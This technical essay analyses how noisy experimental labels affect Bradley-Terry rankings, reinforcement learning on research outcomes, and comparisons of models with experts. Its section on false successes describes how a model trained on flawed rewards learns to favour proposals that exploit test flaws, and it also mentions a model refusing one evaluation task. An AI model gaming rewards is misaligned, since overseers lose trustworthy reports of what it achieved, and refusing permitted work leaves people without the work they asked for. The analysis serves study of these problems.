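The Bradley-Terry model covers labels that are wrong because of luck in a close contest. A program that misreads a table can reverse any result, however lopsided. If such mistakes reverse a share η of labels at random, the recorded chance that A wins is

*P* = η + (1−2η) · logistic(gap).

This chance can't exceed 1−η, however much better A is. An ordinary fit doesn't account for this ceiling, so it counts every recorded upset as evidence that the ideas are close. The table shows the gap it would estimate for a single pair after unlimited comparisons.

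| True gap | Gap reported with 10% of labels reversed | Gap reported with 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 1.38 |

Small gaps shrink to about 0.8 or 0.6 of their original size, depending on the signal factor, and large gaps shrink much more. With 10% of labels reversed, no reported gap can exceed 2.2. Wen and colleagues found a reversal rate close to 10% early in their checking.

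The ranking can change because the gaps don't all shrink by the same factor. Suppose A's true score is 4 points above a common baseline, and A has been tested only against that baseline. B's true score is 3 points above the baseline, but B has been tested only against an intermediate method, halfway between B and the baseline. With 10% of labels reversed, A's fitted score is 2.05 above the baseline. Each of B's two steps of 1.5 shrinks to 1.12, so B's fitted score is 2.24 above the baseline, ahead of A. Random label errors can therefore produce a systematic error in the scores that depends on which comparisons were made.

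The remedy is to put the formula with η into the likelihood. If η is right, the estimated gaps approach the true ones as data accumulates. But the log-likelihood can have several peaks, so the search may stop at the wrong one. A team can estimate η from anchor points, such as comparisons between a modern method and one that ignores its input.

Correcting for the mistakes doesn't restore the lost information. At a 10% mistake rate, measuring a very small gap takes 1.6 times as many comparisons as it would without mistakes, the same multiplier as before. A gap of 2 takes 2.3 times as many and a gap of 4 takes about nine times as many, because real wins by the weaker idea become hard to distinguish from recording mistakes.

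### Keeping the winner or the margin

Most experiments produce two scores, and recording only that A beat B discards the margin between them. How much information this loses depends on the true gap. If scores are normally distributed with a known standard deviation and the pair is nearly tied, knowing the winner gives 64% as much information about the gap as knowing the margin. A learner that sees only winners would then need about 1.6 times as many comparisons as one that sees margins.

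| True gap, in standard deviations of a single run | Share of the margin's information that the winner keeps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 4 | 2% |

At the average published improvement of two standard deviations, recording the margin of each comparison would help a learner that estimates scores from features about as much as tripling the number of comparisons that record only the winner. This requires no new experiments if the scores are already in the records.

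However, margins need a common scale before a learner can compare them. An improvement of 2 points is strong evidence on a benchmark where repeated runs differ by 0.2, but means little on a small mathematics test where they differ by 5. Other papers report perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, where lower is better and the units can't be compared with accuracy points. Dividing each margin by the standard deviation of repeated runs would put them all on one scale, but a learner can only do this where someone has measured that deviation.

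Margins are also sensitive to accidents. Suppose A is 1 point better than B in nine comparisons, but in the tenth A's training run collapses and scores 40 points lower than B. The average margin is then 3.1 points in B's favour, while the count of winners is 9 to 1 for A. A reversed metric also distorts the average margin more than the count, because it turns a large gain into an equally large loss.

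Recording only the winner of each comparison is therefore safer when results are pooled from many papers, while recording margins is better when one laboratory ran all the experiments under fixed conditions. A dataset could also record "clearly better", "slightly better" or "no difference", which keeps some information about the size of the difference without letting one collapsed run dominate. Fang and colleagues describe a family of models that includes Bradley-Terry and also covers ties, ordered categories like these and numerical margins.

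Comparing two ideas has no such advantage in information over testing each against a fixed bar. A comparison reflects the features of two ideas, but also the noise from two runs. If the bar is close to the average result, the learner gets about as much information from a single "worked" or "failed" label as from a comparison, which takes two runs instead of one unless several comparisons share a baseline. The benefit of the extra run is that it cancels out everything the two ideas have in common, such as an unusually easy benchmark, and the learner doesn't have to choose a bar.

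### When no set of scores fits

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that ideas have a single order of merit. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as it beats either's neighbour in that chain. Rock, paper and scissors violate this, and so can research methods, even without any noise. Suppose the label goes to whichever method wins on more of three benchmarks, as in the data of Wen and colleagues:

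| | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | A | B | C |
| Benchmark 2 | B | C | A |
| Benchmark 3 | C | A | B |

If idea A beats B on two benchmarks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, no set of scores, one per idea, can reproduce all three labels. Fang and colleagues explain this limit by counting parameters. The win probabilities among *n* ideas can involve *n*(*n*−1)/2 separate numbers, but the model has only *n*−1. For 100 ideas, that is 4,950 numbers compared with 99.

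A program will fit Bradley-Terry scores even when the model is false. Pukdee and colleagues prove that with enough data it arrives at the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true win probabilities, on average over pairs weighted by how often each occurs in the data. These weights affect the final answer only when the model is false. In that case, two laboratories could study the same ideas, collect unlimited results and still rank the ideas differently because they compared the pairs in different proportions.

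One test fitted the model to two sets of artificial preferences, one that followed the model's assumptions and one that didn't. Going from 128 to 131,072 comparisons cut the average error in the predicted win probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points in the first case, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 in the second. In both cases the scores approached the best available ones. Most of the remaining error in the second case came from the model itself, so more data could not remove it.

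The same work shows that some set of scores always fits if the winner and the loser in each pair come from two separate sources, independently of each other once the goal is fixed. The researchers warn about pairs in which someone made the winner by editing the loser. Much of machine-learning research produces such pairs, since a new method is often an old one with a part changed. This doesn't prove that scores fail for research ideas, because scores can also fit dependent pairs, but nothing guarantees that they will.

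Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, give a partial answer to how far data must depart from the Bradley-Terry model before its ranking suffers. They compare that ranking with the Borda ranking, which orders ideas by their average chance of beating the others. Among *n* ideas, a departure of order 1/√*n* is enough to make the two rankings disagree. Their test can detect departures of order 1/√(*nk*) when every pair has been compared *k* times. With only a few comparisons per pair, the test may therefore miss a departure large enough to change the ranking, and in collections of published results most pairs have never been compared at all.

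Some of this matters less if the learner only has to pick winners. Sun and colleagues argue that scores need only rank ideas correctly, not give correct win probabilities. They propose a simpler alternative, an ordinary classifier that looks at one item at a time and predicts whether it won or lost. It still produces a single ranking, so it cannot represent cycles either.

A model that reads both descriptions together and names a winner, as in the task that Wen and colleagues set, does not have to assume that ideas fit a single ranking. It can learn that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But it has more to learn, because a result for A against B does not automatically inform its prediction for A against C. It can also pick a different winner when the same two ideas appear in the opposite order. A laboratory with 100 proposals would need to run up to 4,950 predictions and then decide how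 to handle any cycles.

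## Using experimental results as rewards in reinforcement learning

A model can also learn research judgment through reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the rewards come from recorded results, random errors increase the data needed by about as much as they do when a learner studies labelled examples. Errors that the model can learn to cause are more dangerous, because training then rewards it for causing more of them.

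### How a result becomes an update

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common method for language models. Given a pair of ideas, the model writes, say, eight forecasts. Each gets a reward of 1 if it names the recorded winner and 0 if it doesn't. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the label is "A beat B" and six forecasts name A, the average is 0.75, so each forecast of A scores +0.58 and each forecast of B scores −1.73. Training then updates the model's parameters to make forecasts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If all eight forecasts agree, the pair doesn't change the model.

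Mule et al. and Tong et al. have separately used reinforcement learning on pairs of ideas. The same method can train a model to propose experiments. The model writes eight proposals for one research goal, someone runs them, and each proposal earns a reward of 1 if its label is "worked".

Random errors shrink the update. Let *r* be the reward that the true verdict would give an answer, *R* the recorded reward, and *g* the change in the model's parameters that would make that answer more likely. If the chance of an error depends only on the true verdict, *R* averages *a* + *J*·*r*, where *J* is the signal factor 1 − *a* − *b*. Writing E for an average over all the answers the model might give, the expected update is

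E[*R*·*g*] = *a*·E[*g*] + *J*·E[*r*·*g*] = *J*·E[*r*·*g*].

The first term vanishes because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so the changes that would make each answer more likely cancel out on average. The remaining term is the update from correct rewards multiplied by *J*, so it points in the same direction as that update as long as *J* is positive.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the recorded rewards changes the size of the update slightly. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average difference in score between good and bad answers is then *J* divided by that standard deviation. If half the answers are good, *a* is 5% and *b* is 40%, this difference is 1.17, compared with 2 for correct rewards. The update is therefore 0.59 times the size it would be with correct rewards, which is close to *J* (0.55).

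### More steps and more results

With a *J* of 0.5, each update moves the model about half as far in the right direction, so training needs roughly twice as many steps. In general, the number of steps is proportional to 1/*J*.

The number of results needed grows faster than the number of steps, because errors shrink the useful part of each update but not its random variation. When *J* is 1/2, the model takes twice as many steps to move as far as it would have with correct rewards, and the random part of its movement has twice the variance. Using twice as many results in each step brings the variance back down, so training needs four times as many results in total. In general, it needs 1/*J*² times as many. At a flip rate of 17%, training needs 1.5 times as many steps and 2.3 times as many results. A learner that studies labelled pairs also needs 2.3 times as many results.

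For a forecaster, these results have to come from different pairs. Sampling 80 forecasts instead of eight about one pair makes the update more precise, but the rewards for all 80 depend on the same label. If that label is wrong, the more precise update still moves the model in the wrong direction.

### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests, which run a program and check its output, determined whether each attempt was correct, and the researchers flipped some of the resulting rewards at random. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each, and measured how often the model solved a new problem on its first attempt. Before training, it did so 12.8% of the time.

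| *J* | False-success rate | False-failure rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The boundary is at a *J* of 0, as the derivation predicts. The model barely changed when *J* was 0, and it lost almost all its ability when *J* was slightly negative.

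The two rows with a *J* of 0.3 differ because false successes did more harm than false failures. When most attempts fail, false successes outnumber the few real ones. If every problem had a 12.8% success rate and each group had eight attempts, the average update would be about 25% larger with only false failures than with only false successes. The theory predicts that false failures do more harm late in training, when most attempts succeed, but these runs ended long before that.

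Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect how fast a model learns but not its final accuracy. Their runs were too short to confirm this, and they left out a common part of the method, a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Their equations show that the model stops improving once this penalty offsets the effect of the rewards. A smaller *J* weakens the effect of the rewards, so the model ends up less accurate however long it trains.

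Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared errors that affect a whole group with errors that affect single attempts in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python exercises. In the main experiment, they reversed every test result in a group with probability *p*, just as a wrong label does to a group of forecasts. The reversal changes the sign of every score, so the average update is 1−2*p* times what it would be with correct rewards. Late in training, the average share of tests passed was 89.0% with correct rewards. It stayed within 1 point of that at every error rate tested up to 20%, was 2 points lower at 30%, and was much lower at 40% and above. But the 95% interval for the change at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and the validation set had only 90 problems.

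Flipping the rewards of single attempts seemed to do more harm than flipping those of a whole group. At a rate of 10%, the model finished at 86.3% with single flips, 88.3% with whole-group flips and 88.4% with correct rewards, although only two runs used single flips. One reason may be that when all eight attempts in a group are correct, flipping every reward leaves the rewards equal, so the model doesn't change. With independent flips at 10%, 57% of such groups would contain reward differences caused entirely by errors. The rewards for a model that proposes experiments have this independent noise, because each proposal has its own experiment.

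### Fresh errors and recorded errors

In both studies, the researchers drew new errors each time the model attempted a problem, but the error in a recorded result is fixed. If the dataset lists A as beating B when B is better, every pass over the data rewards the same wrong forecast.

Suppose the flip rate is 17% and the model trains on the same pair nine times. If each reward had a new, independent error, most of the nine would favour the wrong idea only 1% of the time, but when a recorded label is reused, all nine favour the wrong idea 17% of the time. The model can still do well on new pairs because errors on different pairs partly cancel when the pairs share features, but the number of distinct results limits this benefit. At this flip rate, the 6,000 training pairs of Wen and colleagues are equivalent to about 2,600 error-free ones, whether the model trains on them once or a hundred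 times.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested fixed errors by replacing the correct answers to a share of 2,048 training questions with the model's own most common wrong answer to each. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most models did nearly as well as with correct answers. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with 70% wrong. Llama models (Meta's open models) got worse in those subjects once half the answers were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles. In mathematics, the Llama models learned the wrong answers nearly as fast as the right ones, which suggests that they were memorizing the errors.

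The tolerance for 70% wrong answers in mathematics can't apply to comparisons between ideas, because a comparison has only two possible answers. A wrong label therefore always rewards the wrong one, and a forecaster trained with 70% of its labels wrong would learn to pick the worse idea. In mathematics, a wrong answer key rewards only one of many possible wrong answers, so most mistakes still earn no reward.

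Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that some earlier evidence that reinforcement learning tolerates wrong answers came from mislabelled data. An earlier study had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers that were supposed to be all wrong and reported only a small loss in accuracy, but about 16% of those answers were right. After Zhu and Kang removed these, accuracy on mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers and by 9.8 points with 100%. Human errors also reduced accuracy. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and training on the uncorrected version gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy across five models.

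The two papers' results conflict less than their titles do. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, attributes the difference mainly to the kind of noise. Plesner and colleagues used random flips, while Zhu and Kang used fixed wrong answers that matched the model's own mistakes. At low error rates the results barely conflict, since a loss of 1.5 points lies within the interval that Plesner and colleagues report at a 20% error rate.

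Other differences are harder to explain. In experiments by Lv and co-authors that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B's score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed. The signal factor *J* is 0.2 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, so judging by *J* alone, the Llama model should have had the easier task.

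Earlier training may account for this. Rahman and colleagues trained a small Llama model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. This model then improved with 70% of the answers wrong, while the standard version did not. But they used different models and a different training algorithm from Lv and co-authors, so this explanation is a guess.

The derivation conflicts most sharply with experiments when *J* is zero, where it predicts no systematic gain. According to Gupta and Joshi, one team gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B entirely random rewards, and the model's score on the same 500 problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Some researchers think that a limit on the size of each update, which most versions of the method include, happens to strengthen useful behaviors the model already has. Others suspect that its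 original training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The cause is still unsettled, but the possibility that the model trained on the test problems is a reason to test a forecaster of research results only on experiments that finished after its training data ends.

### False successes that a model can learn to produce

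No answer makes a random error more likely, so the model can't learn to cause one. But if a systematic error leads to false successes for answers with some property, and the model sometimes produces such answers, training will make them more common.

Suppose 99% of a model's proposals are ordinary, and 20% of these work. The other 1% never work, but a flaw in the test records 95% of them as successes. At the start, only about 1% of the proposals that don't work are recorded as successes, so the signal factor is 0.99 and an audit would find almost nothing wrong. But the second kind of proposal receives an average reward of 0.95, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary kind. If each training step raises the odds of the second kind by 8%, a plausible rate for a gap of that size, it makes up half of all proposals after about 60 steps and 99% after about 120. By then, the recorded success rate has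 risen from 21% to 94%, while the true success rate has fallen from 20% to 0.2%.

This collapse happens because the flawed proposals replace the good ones. If the model can instead add the same property to both good and bad proposals, the result is a plateau. Nearly every proposal in a group then earns a 1, so the scores barely differ and the model stops learning which proposals are better.

The initial error rate matters less than how often the model finds a flaw in the reward by chance and how much more reward it gets from exploiting the flaw than from doing the task properly. Gupta and Joshi report arithmetic experiments by Egashira and co-authors that are consistent with this. With correct rewards, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. Rewarding one learnable type of false success reduced accuracy to 0.6%, and rewarding another limited it to 64.3%. The model didn't learn to exploit a third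 type, which was rewarded only half the time.

Exploiting a flaw in the reward that works half the time could be a good strategy in research, because most ideas fail and an honest proposal may earn a reward only one time in five. The same strategy would be a poor one in arithmetic, where a learner does better by solving the problem.

Egashira and co-authors also tried replacing the faulty rewards with trusted ones on some steps. When they did this every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse took trusted rewards on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the property that had earned false rewards. A laboratory would have to verify half of its experiments carefully to do the same.

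### Forecasting results or choosing experiments

A model that only forecasts recorded results can learn systematic errors in the labels, such as the reversed metrics described earlier, but its forecasts can't influence the labels. Gupta and Joshi find that errors tied to particular questions, which a model can't trigger, tend to reduce accuracy gradually or stay within bounds.

A model that also chooses experiments does influence its labels, because some kinds of experiment are more likely than others to produce a false success. Suppose it can propose two kinds:

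| | First kind | Second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that are really good | 30% | 10% |
| False-success rate | 5% | 40% |
| False-failure rate | 20% | 10% |
| Signal factor | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Recorded successes | 27.5% | 45% |

A forecaster trained on these results would predict failure for both kinds and would be right 70% and 90% of the time. A model rewarded for recorded successes would shift towards the second kind, raising its recorded success rate from 27.5% to 45% but lowering its true success rate from 30% to 10%. This would happen even though the signal factor *J* is positive for both kinds, so a positive *J* protects the model only if the error rates are similar across the experiments it can choose between.

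The model also changes its data by choosing which experiments to run. As it moves to the second kind, the false-success rate across all its results climbs from 5% towards 40%, so error rates measured at the start no longer apply. It will also stop proposing ideas that often fail because they are hard to implement, and so will not get the results that could have corrected its low estimates of them.

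One advantage of a learner that chooses its experiments is that it can request a repeat with a new seed. The repeat would have a new random error instead of the recorded one, but it would share any bug in the original experiment.

### Correcting the rewards

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections for random errors. The backward correction replaces each recorded reward *R* with

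(*R* − *a*) / *J*.

This applies to rewards the same correction used earlier for penalties, so good ideas again earn 1 on average and bad ideas earn 0. A team has to know both error rates to use it, and a small *J* magnifies both the random variation and any mistake in those rates.

The forward correction needs only the false-failure rate, *b*. It weights a recorded success by *b* and a recorded failure by *b* − 1. With *a* at 5% and *b* at 40%, the weights are 0.4 and −0.6. Good ideas then receive an average weight of 0 and bad ones an average of −*J*, or −0.55, so training discourages bad proposals and, on average, neither encourages nor discourages good ones.

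These weights are the recorded reward minus 0.6. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update, by the same cancellation as in the derivation of *J*, so the forward correction doesn't move the model in a better direction on average than uncorrected rewards would. Any benefit must come from replacing the group comparison, which changes how much the updates vary and how they interact with the penalty and the limit on update size. GRPO's subtraction and division would completely undo either correction if it came first, so Cai and colleagues apply both corrections after that step.

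To estimate *b*, the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, they have a second, small model recheck a random sample of the rejected answers during training. If the checker accepts 100 answers and rejects 400, and the second model overturns 5 of the 40 rejections it rechecks, then about 50 of the 400 rejected answers were probably correct. That puts *b* at 50 out of 150, or 33%. The method assumes that the checker almost never accepts a wrong answer and that the second model is right. A laboratory could do the same by carefully rerunning a random sample of its failed experiments.

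On six mathematics tests, rechecking combined with the forward correction beat uncorrected rewards by 1.4 to 2.4 points for each of four small models. The gain was much larger in an artificial test, where 20% of wrong answers passed and 5% or 45% of correct ones failed, depending on their format. Accuracy fell from 20.3% to 17.6% without a correction, but rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. Both corrections therefore still helped when the error rate varied with answer format. But when Zhu and Kang gave the model fixed wrong answers to half the questions, the forward correction did no better than ordinary GRPO. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested either correction against false successes that a model can learn to produce.

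### From mathematics and code to research

Nearly all this evidence comes from mathematics and code. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and few of the models exceed 32 billion parameters. For the findings to apply to research results, good ideas must be recorded as successes more often than bad ones, by a similar margin for every kind of idea the model compares. The model must also be unable to raise its own false-success rate, which is easier to ensure when it forecasts results than when it chooses ideas.

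Even then, research gives a weaker signal than mathematics, because a description of two methods doesn't settle which will win, whereas a mathematics problem contains everything needed to find its answer. Suppose the better forecast for a pair of methods is right 80% of the time and 17% of labels are wrong. That forecast earns a reward 70% of the time, and the opposite forecast earns one 30% of the time. For a mathematics problem with two possible answers and the same share of wrong labels, the figures would be 83% and 17%. The gap in average reward is 40 points for research and 66 for mathematics, so an equally reliable update takes about 2.8 times as many results in research.

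Experimental results are also much harder to get than checked mathematics answers. A program can check another answer at almost no cost, so a model can practise on thousands of problems with many attempts at each. A new research result costs around $160 in computing, based on the earlier figures, and forecasting an old result again adds no evidence about which idea is better.

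## How experts and trained predictors have scored

In the most direct comparison so far between researchers and a model trained on recorded results, the model picked the better idea in 29 of 45 pairs, and a majority vote of five researchers picked it in 22. The same model was right 77% of the time on a much larger test that no researchers took. These results suggest that learners already judge ideas better than experts, but 45 pairs are too few to settle it, and the model's score may come from something other than the results it trained on.

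### When chance is 25%

Language models often choose between two ideas based on the order in which they appear. To remove this effect, Wen and colleagues present each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and count the model as right only if it picks the winner both times. A model that chooses at random each time scores 25% on average. One that always picks the first idea scores 0%, because it picks a different idea each time. One that chooses at random the first time and picks the same idea again after the order is reversed scores 50% on average.

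A score under this rule therefore mixes accuracy with consistency. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports the two separately. Eight models saw 80 pairs of possible next steps for a research project, each pair in both orders. One step in each pair was the recommendation of the project's own authors. The models chose that step in both orders for 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, and changed their answer with the order for 12.5% to 28.7%. Ten people who saw each pair in only one order chose it 61.1% of the time. Trehan and Chopra don't compare the two sets of figures, because people who see only one order can't change their answer with the order. Adding half of a model's changed answers to its score makes it comparable to the human score. For example, a model that is right in both orders on 50% of pairs and changes its answer on 25%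 would be right 62.5% of the time, on average, if it saw each pair in only one order.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% on the pairs of Wen and colleagues, who call this no better than guessing. The score alone doesn't show that untrained models can't do the task, because a pair counts as correct only if the model picks the right idea in both orders. That description is right if GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its answer when the order was swapped. If it changed its answer on 30% of pairs, it was right 67% of the time in a single order, which would be a respectable result.

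The human experts in that study gave one answer per pair, so guessing would have scored 50% on average. The stricter rule for the model could have lowered its score in the comparison but not raised it.

### Winners taken from papers and leaderboards

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas and tested it on 1,585 other pairs. At least one idea in each test pair appeared after June 2024, the model's knowledge cutoff. A second program finds and summarizes related papers from before that date, and the fine-tuned model reads the summaries alongside the two ideas. The fine-tuned model scored 77% on the test pairs.

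Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on the winners. When the researchers instead trained the model to write out its reasoning before answering, it scored 48%. For GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning, the search helped only when it summarized whole papers, which raised the model's score on 600 pairs from 42.0% to 53.0%. Using only abstracts lowered the score to 38.8% because they led the model to favour older ideas.

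To compare the model with people, the researchers chose 45 pairs on five topics in natural language processing (NLP), such as reasoning and long documents, and recruited five experts for each topic. Of these 25 experts, 68% had published on their topic. The experts' majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs. The model was right on 64.4%, well below its score on the full test.

Wen and colleagues also picked the best expert on each topic, and these five together scored 60.0%. But they chose these experts by their scores on the same pairs, which favors lucky guessers. If five people guess independently on nine pairs, the best of them gets 69% right on average, so a score of 60% is no evidence that even the best experts could predict these results.

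The experts also agreed with one another little more than they would have by chance. Each expert's answer matched the majority on 75.1% of pairs, compared with the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins. A majority vote is more accurate than its individual voters when each is right more often than not and their mistakes differ. The experts' mistakes did differ, so the vote's failure suggests that their individual answers contained little information about which idea would win.

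The last test used 33 pairs from an earlier study in which NLP researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. Each pair compared a new, unpublished idea with its baseline, and the model judged 21 pairs correctly (63.6%). Random guessing, with one consistent answer per pair, would do at least that well about 8% of the time. If the baseline won 21 of the 33 pairs, always choosing the baseline would have matched the model's score.

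Mule and colleagues got almost the same headline score with a far smaller model. They trained Qwen3-8B on 10,619 pairs from NLP leaderboards, and it scored 77.1% on 869 test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. Accuracy rose from 70.9% when the gap between the two ideas was about one standard deviation to 85.6% at two, and was 84.6% at three. Larger gaps make the better idea easier to recognize and wrong labels rarer.

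The trained model's score fell to 45.7% on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties. The change of field is one possible reason, but these pairs were also more recent and included the near-ties that the main dataset leaves out. GPT-5, which had not trained on either set, fell from 61.1% to 46.0%, so the new pairs were probably harder in general. The trained model fell twice as far and lost its whole lead over GPT-5, which suggests that much of what it had learned applied only to NLP.

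Some of what it learned carries over to data made differently. On the test pairs of Wen and colleagues, a model with the same training scored 63.4%. A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 67.5%, about 10 points below the model Wen and colleagues trained on pairs of the same kind as the test.

### Citations as a substitute for results

Citations supply far more labels than experiments do. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited clearly more than the other. They used reinforcement learning to train models to pick the more-cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy under the two-order rule from 69.7% to 82.7%, just above the 81.6% that GPT-5.4 scored without this training.

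The model still scored 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the training period. Its skill also transferred to peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference, where its accuracy was 88.5%. To check that the model wasn't just recognizing famous authors or fashionable subjects, the researchers compared papers linked to the same faculty member and, separately, papers on closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points.

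But the model learned to predict citations. In one of the researchers' examples, it favours a training algorithm over a way of generating training data because work on algorithms tends to stay relevant for longer. That is a sensible reason to expect more citations, but it would apply equally if the algorithm worked slightly worse than its rivals. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations are imperfect feedback and can arrive late, and Trehan and Chopra add that they reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories. Tong and colleagues also didn't compare the model with human judges, so its score of 82.7% doesn't show that a learner has overtaken experts at predicting citations or at judging ideas.

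### Newer models without special training

The models that scored near 50% in Wen and colleagues' study date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models do better without fine-tuning on outcomes. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose code changes for eight machine-learning tasks, carried out the changes, and asked five models to forecast each new score. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of 269 changes, and GPT-6 Astra did so for 76%.

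Predicting the size of the effect was harder. Opus 5.5's forecasts shared about half their variation with the measured changes (R² = 0.49). Every model underestimated large effects. Assuming a bell-curve distribution, choosing the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would capture about 70% of the gain from the best idea available.

This task is easier than choosing between two published methods. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to be designed to make the score worse, and a forecaster may be able to recognize such a change from its code. The tasks also come from past public competitions, so the models may have read about what works on them. Even so, the result makes it risky to assume that an untrained model starts with no knowledge.

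*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can forecast the outcome of a training run from its first 20%, along with its settings and code. In one set of runs, the change in the code took effect only after that point, so the early scores revealed little. Choosing the run that was ahead at that point was right for 46% of 36 pairs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 got all 36 right from a description of the change. A model with 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on public records of other runs, matched the best large model at forecasting training losses but did worse on the noisier rewards from reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model's results are some direct evidence that models can learn this kind of judgment from recorded runs.

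### Judging research before anyone knows the result

Someone forecasting published results may already have read about them, or about later work that depends on them. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn avoid this with eight new, unpublished tasks in areas such as selecting training text and fine-tuning. The person or model under test describes experiments in words, and a separate AI agent writes the code and reports the results, so programming skill has little effect. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100 processor.

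The 24 human experts came from organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and the models were compared with the better attempt. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach its final score and a model reached the same score in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

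Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 is an average over its runs, so the comparison favours the humans by setting a typical run of the model against the best of a few human attempts. The interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there are few tasks and the multipliers vary enormously between them. The model refused one of the eight tasks, and its multiplier on the other seven was 2.25. The model was also cheaper, at $282 a run compared with $9,123 for a human attempt.

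This is the best evidence that a model has overtaken experts at one part of research judgment, running a series of experiments and learning from each. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a separate skill, predicting a result in advance, on 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts. The models saw the previous experiments and scores from the same attempt and forecast the next score. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61 of a typical step between experiments, and run-to-run noise makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The latest models closed about half of the gap between those two figures, but no human experts made the same forecasts.

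On TASTE, where the right answer is the proposal that experienced safety researchers prefer, Baig and colleagues found that experts scored 77% and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. Chance is 50% because they average over both orders of the two proposals. All the other models scored within two standard deviations of chance.

The 77% is how often other researchers agreed with the benchmark's answers after heavy filtering. When ten researchers rated the proposals alone, their preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs and only judgments made with strong confidence were kept. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale raised it further.

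### Expert forecasts in other fields

Experts also do poorly at forecasting some experiments outside machine learning. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a page to different visitors to find out which works better. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), fifteen people with at least two years' experience running such tests forecast the results of 50 of them. They were right 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% when highly confident. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50.

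Unlike the NLP experts, the forecasters agreed strongly with one another, with a correlation of 0.54 between their answers. Fifteen forecasters this correlated provide about as much information as 15/(1 + 14 × 0.54), or 1.8, independent ones. Voting can't correct mistakes that nearly everyone makes, so a laboratory should check that its senior researchers have been right in the past before treating their agreement as evidence.

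In neuroscience, Luo and colleagues found that language models beat experts at telling a published abstract from a copy with altered results. Wen and colleagues consider that task much easier than their own, since even a small fine-tuned model gets more than 80% right. The unchanged text in the abstract may make it easier to guess which result is the original.

### How many pairs a fair test needs

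For a score *p* on *n* independent pairs, the 95% interval is about

±1.96 √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*).

A score of 60% on 45 pairs has a margin of error of ±14 points. The majority vote scored 48.9%, with a margin of ±14.6 points, so its true accuracy on such pairs could be from about 34% to 63%. The table gives the margin of error for each of the main tests. Its fourth column shows the score of a model that chooses each answer by a separate coin toss.

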